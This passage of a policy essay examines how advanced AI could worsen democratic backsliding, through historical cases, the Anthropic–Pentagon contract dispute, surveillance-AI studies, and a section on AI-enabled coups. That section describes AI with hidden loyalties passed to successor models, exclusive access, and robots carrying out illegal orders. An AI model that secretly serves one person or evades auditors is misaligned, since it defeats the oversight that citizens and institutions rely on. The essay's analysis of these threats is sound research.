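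The formula also assumes that h stays constant, though h rose after the Cold War and could rise again. The formula doesn't apply to the United States or the United Kingdom, whose democracies have already started to decline. For them, the starting point is the yearly breakdown rate of 12 percent, adjusted well downward for strong courts and long democratic experience. Nobody has good data on how far to adjust it for a country as unusual as the United States.

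### Why the arrival date of advanced AI matters

Forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Everyone who worked on the update thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The same month, Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

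In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform strong professionals (those at the 90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records of past predictions.

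Different definitions don't explain the gap, because beating top experts at virtually everything is, if anything, harder than reaching the panel's milestone. But the panel answered about half a year earlier, and the AI Futures Project has since sharply shortened its forecasts.

If AI of this kind arrives by 2028, the two-year row of the table applies. Even at the higher rate, a healthy democracy has only a 5 percent chance of starting to decline in that time, and about a 1 percent chance of also breaking down, so long-run trends in the Netherlands or Japan hardly matter. Most of the people who would make the decisions already hold office or soon will. President Trump's term runs until January 2029, the new Congress sits from January 2027, Lee's term in South Korea lasts until 2030, and Xi Jinping faces no term limit in China. France and Taiwan are exceptions, with presidential elections in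 2027 and January 2028 respectively.

A short horizon also leaves little time for recovery. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues found that the average reversal comes about five years after a decline begins. V-Dem dates the start of the American decline to 2024, so a typical recovery would start around 2029. Most declines eventually reverse, but that does not help a planner who expects advanced AI in 2028. That planner should care much more about what the current administration will agree to and what the new Congress can enforce.

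If advanced AI arrives around 2050, who holds office today will hardly matter. Americans will have held six more presidential elections by then. The table gives a 29 to 93 percent chance that at least one of the four chip-making states will have started a serious decline, and several countries may have declined and recovered more than once. A plan for 2050 has to work whichever states are in decline that year, so it can't rely on a list of democracies written in 2026.

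The next American president takes office in January 2029, after the AI Futures Project's date and possibly only months after Sentinel's, so even a small delay could change who makes the most important decisions. If progress ran eighteen months slower than both forecasts, a different administration would make those decisions, and voters would have had a say in choosing it.

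## How governments have used powerful technology when checks were weak

Whoever holds office when advanced AI arrives will decide how to use it, and others may or may not be able to refuse. V-Dem's experts can rate courts and legislatures before then, but they can't observe how a government would behave with such a technology. Some evidence comes from cases in which a government, or people trying to replace one, had a powerful technology within reach and few people could stop them.

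### A nuclear test during a revolt

On April 22, 1961, Radio Algiers announced that the army had seized control of Algeria and the Sahara. Four French generals had revolted against President Charles de Gaulle because they feared he was secretly negotiating Algeria's independence. The revolt lasted four days, according to the historian Maurice Vaïsse's *The Algiers Putsch* (2021). The Sahara mattered because France tested its nuclear weapons there, at Reggane, and a team was preparing the fourth test.

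The team set off the device on April 25, as the revolt was failing. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais argues that the crisis made the people in charge at Reggane go ahead sooner than they otherwise would have, despite bad weather and worries that they had not had enough time to prepare. They had scheduled the test well before the revolt, according to Jadaliyya's *An Atomic “Adventure” in Empire*, so the generals could only have affected its exact date. The physicist Yves Rocard supported Tertrais's account in a passage that the blog Cockpitdz quotes, recalling that the team ignored the weather and the needs of its own measurements to rid the site of any atomic bomb.

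Nobody knows whether the generals would have tried to take the bomb. Brian Michael Jenkins, who wrote a book about the episode, thinks they "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device" (RAND, *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins*, 2013). His caution seems right. An army can't necessarily deliver a test device as a weapon, so the generals would probably have used it mainly to frighten Paris.

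The generals needed the army in Algeria to follow them, and much of it didn't. On April 23, de Gaulle broadcast an order to disobey them, and many conscripts heard it on transistor radios and stopped cooperating. The team at Reggane could refuse to help the generals by setting off the bomb in a test. As a result, France lost some of the measurements it had wanted. People near the site may also have been harmed, since the team fired without weather precautions and the army used the test to see how soldiers would react to nuclear war. De Gaulle took emergency powers and kept them for months after the revolt ended.

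The team could put the bomb out of the rebels' reach because there was only one. An AI model is a file that can be copied, so the staff of a besieged data center could delete their copy and the rebels could still use the model if they already had another copy and machines to run it.

### Spyware for fighting crime and terrorism

Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone without the owner noticing and lets the operator read messages and listen through the microphone. NSO licenses it to governments for use against serious crime and terrorism. *EP Recommendation on Lessons Learned from Misused Spyware* (Wahl, 2023) describes the revelation that governments in over 50 countries had used it on journalists, human rights activists, lawyers and politicians.

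Poland's Law and Justice government and Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary both bought Pegasus, a spyware program for phones. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had used it to hack the phone of the Polish politician Krzysztof Brejza 33 times in 2019. He was running the opposition's campaign in that year's parliamentary election, and state television broadcast doctored versions of messages from his phone.

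After a year-long investigation, the European Parliament's committee of inquiry condemned both governments in May 2023 for major violations of EU law and for dismantling independent oversight, according to the European Parliament's *Spyware*. The committee found that spyware had helped to monitor, discredit and humiliate the opposition, journalists and civil society, according to Daily News Hungary's *European Parliament*. In June the full Parliament voted 411 to 97 for reforms and warned that illicit spyware had put "democracy itself at stake".

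Dominik Tarczyński, a member of the European Parliament for Law and Justice, told Polskie Radio that the committee had set out to confirm what it already believed about Poland and Hungary, and that the EU shouldn't interfere in its members' national security. His first complaint is weak, because Parliament also made recommendations for Greece, Cyprus and Spain. The second is more serious, since states need to keep some surveillance secret. But a government that alone decides what counts as national security can use it to justify spying on an opposition campaign manager, which is presumably why the committee asked for a common EU definition.

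Poland could investigate its government's use of Pegasus spyware only after the ruling Law and Justice party lost the 2023 election. The new parliament opened an inquiry, and in April 2024 the prosecutor general, Adam Bodnar, reported that the previous authorities had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some of them may have been genuine criminal suspects. In September 2024 the Constitutional Tribunal, which Law and Justice had filled with its own judges, declared the parliamentary inquiry unconstitutional.

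NSO, the Israeli defense ministry that licenses its exports, and the agents who ran the software could all have refused to take part. According to Israeli press reports, the ministry dropped Poland and Hungary from its list of approved customers in late 2021, but by then journalists had already exposed the spying in Hungary. If any agents refused, there is little public trace of it. They would have found a refusal hard to justify to a superior, because much of the spying had official approval. Under Orbán, Hungary's justice minister could authorize secret surveillance on national security grounds without asking a judge.

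Nearly all the harm from Pegasus fell on its targets, and very little on the people who sold and operated it. A rule allowing any lawful use would have prevented little of this harm in Hungary, where the law let a minister approve the surveillance.

### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the American government is about a rule of that kind. It came after a year in which the Trump administration used federal money and contracts to pressure universities and law firms. Both sides' emails and memos became public in the litigation that followed. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lays out the undisputed facts.

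American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military users looser terms than it gave the public, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But those terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without a human making the decision.

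Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two bans. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if officials had broken the terms. It also couldn't alter or shut off a model after delivering it.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft clauses by email for three months. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more reliable model could resolve the first objection but not the second.

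On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as a danger to the military and the other treated it as essential.

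Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The government took four measures in response:

| Measure | What it did | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's post, February 27 | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some | California: the agencies that issued final orders to carry it out broke the law |
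| Hegseth's post, the same day | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, even unrelated to the military | California: he had no authority to do this |
| Designation under a 2010 law on defense purchasing | Excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems | California: unlawful |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | Washington: lawful, by two votes to one |

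Officials quickly acted on the president's post. The agency that buys software for the rest of the government suspended Claude the same day, and State Department staff received a message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, also dropped Claude. Lin mentions no agency that openly refused, though she found that five, including NASA, had taken only interim steps.

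Michael wrote the government's justification, a four-page memo, on the next working day. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic had grown more hostile by taking the dispute to the press. He also accused the company of seeking a role in approving operations. He later said he was referring to a December meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to the bans. If that is accurate, his worry was reasonable, because commanders don't want to have to call a supplier in the middle of an operation.

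But Michael's behavior makes it hard to believe he thought Anthropic was a saboteur. On the morning of March 4, the day the company received notice of the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a new contract.

### Two courts

Lin blocked the measures on March 26, within a month of the two posts, and issued a final ruling for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticizing them, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond first. She noted that the government's reasons kept changing. Michael first said Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After the company showed that it had no such access, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box AI model, which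 left only its distrust of the company as a reason.

Lin ruled only partly for Anthropic. She rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

Anthropic separately challenged the designation under the 2018 law in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized,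 according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about how much to defer to the executive. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its product and found none. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could act on a reasonable fear. That standard gives officials a lot of discretion, because a supplier can hardly disprove a fear about what it might do to a future model.

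On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where there is no evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work.

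Refusing was expensive for Anthropic, though less so than the government intended. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen, and Lin answered that her injunction had prevented the damage.

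The refusal did less to limit the Pentagon. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The press obtained an internal memo in which Amodei dismissed that deal's safeguards as "safety theater." Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic. In a competitive market, one company's refusal mostly changes who gets the contract. Even so, Anthropic had some bargaining power because its product was good. By April, the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time.

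The case is mixed evidence about how well American checks work. Agencies obeyed a social media post within hours, and one court gave the Pentagon broad discretion. But another court blocked most of the measures within weeks, and the government had complied with its injunction for more than five months when the final ruling came. In Morland, by contrast, the prime minister would have won in every court by her fourth year.

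### Who should set the terms of military use

Hegseth put the government's case most bluntly in his post, writing that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the case more calmly for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a system that military missions rely on.

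This is a good argument. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but no citizen elected Amodei, and Anthropic could drop both of its bans without asking anyone. Suppliers of other weapons don't usually get to choose the targets. A company with different values might use the same power to withhold AI from a war that most people think is just.

A company's refusal to sell AI for a given purpose amounts to a veto only if the government can't buy it elsewhere. The Pentagon could buy from OpenAI, so Anthropic's bans removed one option and left the decision with the generals. If a single company had the only superintelligence, its refusal would be a veto, and the government's argument would be much stronger. The case for government control therefore gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful and concentrated, which is also when government misuse would be most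 dangerous.

The argument also depends on somebody enforcing the law. The executive's lawyers decide first what is lawful. If they approve a classified surveillance program, the people under surveillance may never learn of it and so be unable to sue. Congress could investigate, but V-Dem's experts think it largely stopped investigating the executive in 2025. "Any lawful use" is a reasonable term when the legislature and courts examine what the government does in secret, but it is a much weaker safeguard without the legislature's scrutiny.

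Congress could meet both sides' concerns by writing the two bans into law, since elected officials would then set the terms. Anthropic's clause was a poor substitute for a law because it covered only one supplier and the company couldn't check whether the Pentagon obeyed it.

### How far these cases go

No court found that the Pentagon had used or planned to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. The government wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose and said it should not need a company's approval. The dispute is therefore good evidence of how an administration treats a company that refuses its demands, but it shows very little about what the administration would do with unrestricted AI.

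Cases like these can also be chosen only from those that became public. If a Polish agent had quietly refused to hack a journalist and his superior had let the matter drop, nobody would have written a report. Misuse that stayed secret is missing too. Three or four such cases are not enough to estimate how often governments misuse a powerful technology or how often refusal works.

These cases also lack a proper comparison. Spain had a much better democracy rating than Hungary, yet the European Parliament's recommendations covered suspected spyware abuse in both countries. In its account of the inquiry, the Parliament says that both authoritarian and democratic governments have used Pegasus widely, "with or without judicial oversight". Weak checks may make misuse more common or harder to stop, but these cases aren't enough to establish either. Testing this would require comparing records from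 countries with strong courts and countries with weak ones, and most governments keep those records secret.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump at the White House. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, also signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which own much of the world's AI compute, did not sign.

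Despite its name, the Accord isn't specifically about AI that is vastly smarter than people. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The promises are not legally binding, but webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories regard them as morally binding and have left room for later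 legislation.

Under the first deadlines, the companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The companies have also set January dates for board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

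Outside auditors could be an improvement, because a company's own staff have reasons to play down a problem. How much the auditors achieve will depend on what they get to see, whom they report to and whether a company can replace one it dislikes. The first deadline will be an early test, since no law would penalize a company for missing it.

According to press reports, the Accord imposes duties on the companies but none on the government. No provision described in those reports would stop an agency from requesting a system to track political opponents, or require it to tell Congress about the request. A safety audit might not flag such a system if it worked as the agency intended.

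All six signed, though any of them could legally have declined. It is unknown what would have happened to a company that refused. Anthropic had long campaigned for AI oversight and might well have signed under any president, but every company present had seen what happened to Anthropic in February.

The White House is considering whether to turn the promises into binding rules. Binding rules would be more effective against a careless company, but they would also give the executive another way to pressure a company that had refused it something else. Morland's government used its licensing law to apply this kind of pressure.

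## How advanced AI could change backsliding itself

Spying on an opposition campaign, or using a license review to punish a disobedient company, still takes many people, any of whom can leak or refuse. AI could reduce the number needed, which would make past recoveries from backsliding a poorer guide to the future, because the rulers in those cases needed other people's cooperation. The effects measured so far come almost entirely from facial recognition, and the effects of the much broader AI that the strategy documents describe are still theoretical.

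### Facial recognition in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether unrest leads local police in China to buy facial recognition, and whether the technology then curbs unrest. They collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They matched these to police contracts with facial-recognition companies, which they identified among about three million government purchases.

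When a prefecture (the level of government below a province) had one standard deviation more unrest in a quarter, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI the next quarter. Local economic trouble might drive both, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only the variation in unrest linked to weather, which can affect whether a protest happens but has little to do with police budgets. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

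Testing whether the technology works is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore looked at weather that usually brings unrest, and found that it brought less in prefectures that already had more police AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. AI and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, banks and schools made no clear difference either, which counts against the idea that well-run places simply have more technology and less unrest.

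The weather varies by chance but AI purchases don't, so another form of repression introduced alongside the AI could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues checked whether past unrest or police hiring explained it and found that neither did. They also caution against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that AI lets a state manage with fewer enforcers, though hiring fewer officers is far from doing without police.

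Repression also helped the industry. Companies that won a police contract after a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. Many of these products were for commercial customers, and the companies were also more likely to start exporting. This is evidence against the view that autocracies stifle their own AI developers, at least for surveillance technology.

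### What happens when other countries buy it

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021. China sold the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. To separate demand for surveillance from ordinary trade, the researchers compared these deals with trade in other advanced products, such as robots. By this measure, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to an established democracy. American sales showed no such difference.

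Autocracies and weak democracies, but not established democracies, were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy from China in a year with one standard deviation more unrest. Those that bought more during unrest saw the quality of their elections fall further. The researchers think a government tightening its control both buys cameras and weakens elections, and they do not conclude that the cameras caused the decline. Buying American technology was associated with a similar but less certain decline, so the buyer's intentions probably matter more than the seller's nationality.

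Only 1 of the 21 heavy buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 light buyers. One would expect this pattern if surveillance AI stops countries from recovering, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

Elections in established democracies did not consistently get worse when governments bought Chinese surveillance AI. This is reassuring, but the comparison groups countries by type, and a country that buys the system as a strong democracy may still have it after backsliding into a weak one. According to Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), 11 African governments have together spent over $2 billion on AI surveillance. Nigeria, which V-Dem places just on the democratic side of the line between democracy and autocracy, spent more than $470 million of that.

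Democratic governments also seek data about people. The University of the Philippines' *Compared to authoritarian governments, democracies request user data from Facebook* (2026) describes a study of 176 countries in which democracies asked Facebook for user data more often than autocracies did. That may reflect well on democracies, since police who follow the law have to ask for data, while secret police can get it without asking. Private companies also collect a great deal of data. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* covers a study of six AI systems, including Flock Safety's network of license plate cameras, which serves American neighborhoods and businesses.

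Democracies differ from China most in what citizens can do about surveillance. *Techno-authoritarian imaginaries and the politics of resistance against facial recognition technology* (Schopmans and Tuncer Ebetürk, 2024) describes people in the United States and the European Union who resist facial recognition before any authoritarian has taken power to misuse it. Chinese citizens have no comparable freedom to campaign against police contracts, so estimates from China probably overstate the effect the same cameras would have in Germany. They may be about right for a democracy that has already weakened its press and courts.

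### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI in place of the people it would otherwise need. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this could happen even in an established democracy. They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers.

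One route to backsliding is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. Suppose a military buys robots during a standoff with a rival, and the head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, his orders must come first. The developers train the robots to obey both him and the law, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots will carry out illegal orders. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, because the head of state has legitimate authority, everyone is in a hurry, and it is hard to specify what a machine should do when he and a court disagree about what is legal.

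AI could also have hidden loyalties, serving one person while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this, and the target could be the elected government. If a company's AI builds the next generation of AI with few people watching, each generation might pass the loyalty to the next, eventually including the systems the army uses. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues considered this very difficult to do unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might talk.

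The remaining route is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might have AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) explains how this could happen without a conspiracy. Companies use their best systems internally first, and if those systems speed up research, the companies have a reason to release less and keep the advantage. The public could then fail to notice how much power a company, or a government working with it, had accumulated.

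Exclusive access is the most relevant of the three to ordinary backsliding. Morland's prime minister needed lawyers to find the retirement-age trick that emptied the senior courts. A leader with the only first-rate AI could search every law in the country for similar openings before the opposition's lawyers had finished reading the first bill.

### When people refused and it made no difference

This argument rests on the historical claim that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. The Algiers revolt failed largely because of such refusal, but refusal also fails quite often.

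In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order that evening. Davidson and colleagues cite this as an example of refusal working, and it eventually did, because public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

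In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him and later imprisoned him, and in June soldiers cleared the streets, killing at least hundreds of people. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland offered to excuse men who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów. About a dozen of some 500 men accepted at first, and the battalion killed around 1,500 people.

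Refusal seems weakest as a safeguard when the ruler can easily replace whoever refuses, when the victims are outsiders, or when the order looks legal. Most steps in democratic backsliding look legal. Few officials refused to help Orbán or Erdoğan take over the courts, and American agencies stopped using Claude within hours of a social media post. AI may therefore remove less of a safeguard during the slow part of backsliding than the theory suggests, because people mostly comply already.

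Losing people who could refuse orders would matter much more at the end of backsliding, when a leader loses an election and decides to stay. Suppose Morland's prime minister needs 20 police and army commanders to help her do it, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing in public. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or 12 percent. If AI lets two commanders do the same job, the chance rises to 0.9^2, or 81 percent. Real commanders watch one another, so obedience and mutiny can both spread, and the true figures would differ. But needing fewer people seems unlikely to make her task harder.

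People who refuse also warn everybody else. Nixon's officials told the whole country that something was wrong by resigning, and software doesn't resign.

AI could also be better than people at refusing illegal orders. If its makers trained it to reject them and the training worked, every copy would do so, and nobody could get around the refusal with threats or by promoting someone more willing. Davidson and colleagues expect real pressure to build military and government AI this way. The safeguard would depend on whoever controls the training, and on the AI knowing enough to recognize an illegal order. A commander could keep it from recognizing one by lying to it.

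### A state that is too strong or too weak

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) worry about two opposite failures. If the state overpowers society, the result is despotism, and if it can't govern, people lose their freedom to gangs, warlords or private powers. A free society has to stay between the two, in what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call a "narrow corridor," where the state is strong enough to keep order and enforce rights, and citizens are organized well enough to restrain it. The corridor is narrow because each side keeps trying to gain power over the other.

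Technology has shifted this balance before. Factories brought workers together, which made strikes and mass protest easier to organize and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to shift the balance in both directions. It could let a government track everyone in detail, which would tighten its control because states control best what they can measure. It could also give private groups abilities that the police can't match.

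A state too weak to protect its citizens can lead to backsliding. Salvadorans re-elected Nayib Bukele by a huge margin in 2024, after he had suspended basic rights to crush the gangs that governed many neighborhoods. If AI made fraud, hacking or terrorism much easier, voters elsewhere might also back leaders who suspend rights to restore order.

This makes policy difficult. Giving many people powerful AI protects against a leader with exclusive access but could leave the state unable to keep order. Restricting it would help the state keep order, at the risk of giving a leader that exclusive access. Bullock and colleagues don't say where the balance lies. The corridor is mostly a metaphor, and there is no measure of how close a country is to either edge.

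### Rules that the next government inherits

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that the rules, checks and records a government puts around its AI as safeguards can backfire when power changes hands. AI gives uncertain answers, so an agency that uses it must turn those answers into fixed standards for what passes review and what gets flagged. A successor who wants to abuse the agency inherits those standards and, because they are stable and predictable, can learn what gets past them.

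If human officers decide each case at Morland's licensing authority, the prime minister must persuade many of them to be unfair in the same way, and some will leak her request. If her predecessor installed an AI reviewer, her staff can keep revising the case against a company critical of her until the system accepts it, and the file will look perfectly regular.

Peterson puts this in a model. Leaving out a term for weaknesses that exist without AI, the chance that an autocrat who takes office destroys the limits on his power is:

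Risk = 1 − (1 − F) × e^(−η × x × s)

Standardizing AI review of government decisions makes violations easier to spot, which lowers F, the chance that openly illegal abuse succeeds. But it also raises the risk by increasing η × x × s, where η is how easily insiders can exploit the review, x is the share of government decisions that go through it, and s is how standardized it is, from 0 to 1. The table uses invented numbers, with η at 0.5.

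| Standardization (s) | Chance that open abuse succeeds (F) | Total risk if AI reviews 10% of decisions | Total risk if AI reviews 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 12% | 26% |
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 33% |

When AI reviews few decisions, more standardization keeps helping, but when it reviews most of them, standardization helps only up to a point and then does harm. Peterson also finds that a system adopted under budget pressure may stay after the pressure has passed, so a later democratic government might remove only part of it. Poland and Hungary have found it hard to replace judges, and they could find it even harder to replace software that pays pensions.

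The model assumes that standard rules help insiders cheat, so it isn't evidence that they do. Peterson accepts that ordinary paperwork can create the same weakness. In his model, record-keeping without uniform criteria only lowers risk, and a log showing thirty rejected drafts of the same case would be excellent evidence in court. But that requires independent judges, and Morland's judges are no longer independent.

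### Reasons for doubt

AI could help the people who hold governments to account. A small newspaper could search a million leaked documents, and a legislative committee could check a ministry's accounts without hiring fifty auditors. Bullock and colleagues hope AI could keep representatives better informed about what their constituents want. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* argues that AI's effects depend heavily on existing institutions and civil society, and that autocracies aren't simply benefiting from it.

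This is plausible, but lack of staff was not the main problem in recent cases. V-Dem's experts think Congress largely stopped investigating the president in 2025, though it had the same powers and resources as before. The lower house of Poland's parliament opened its Pegasus inquiry only after the government changed. AI can make investigators much more effective, but only if fear or loyalty doesn't keep them from investigating.

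Competition between AI suppliers is a stronger reason for hope. If an army buys from several companies, no single executive can build a secret loyalty into all its systems, and no laboratory has the only advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues agree that the risk of a coup is significantly higher with a single leading project. They still think the risk is serious with several projects, partly because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed out.

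Competition among AI suppliers makes it harder for a company to seize power, but it does less to restrain a government, because having several suppliers makes it easier to find one that will do what the government wants. The Pentagon, for example, turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. Whether competition is reassuring therefore depends on whether a company or a government seems more dangerous.

Skeptics can also point out that the scenarios rely on AI that does not yet exist. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025, but argue that AI is improving fast enough for such systems to arrive soon, so safeguards have to be ready beforehand. Still, no army has replaced its infantry with robots, and the most alarming scenarios need something close to that. Armies buy equipment slowly, so there should be some warning.

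### What to watch for

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could collect in the next few years.

| Where to look | Would support the worry | Would support the doubters |
|---|---|---|
| Police and army staffing | Forces shrink after buying AI, and fewer people direct them | Staffing and chains of command hardly change |
| Disputed orders | Officials refuse, and leaders use AI to do the job instead | AI systems reject illegal orders in real disputes, and leaders can't override them |
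| Access to the best AI | Laboratories keep their strongest systems to themselves for longer | Courts, journalists and opposition parties get similar systems within months |
| Recoveries from backsliding | Heavy users of surveillance AI recover less often, in a sample much larger than 44 countries | They recover as often as other countries |
| Changes of government | A new leader turns inherited AI review against opponents without changing the rules | Courts use the system's records to catch the abuse |

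oiip's *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* suggests that 2026 could be a turning point for protest, when protesters who hide their identities either develop an effective alternative to mass demonstrations or permanently lose ground to surveillance. If large protests continue in heavily monitored cities, the Chinese estimates may not apply widely.

Hidden loyalties are the hardest to study, because a model with a well-hidden loyalty looks the same as a model with none. Auditors could prove that such loyalties are possible by finding one in a widely used model, but finding nothing would be reassuring only if their tools were about as good as those of the laboratory that built the model.

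## Which AI plans hold up if a government stops being accountable

Governments will have to decide who controls advanced AI before researchers know how much it worsens backsliding, but they can still ask how badly each plan would go wrong if the government at its center stopped being accountable.

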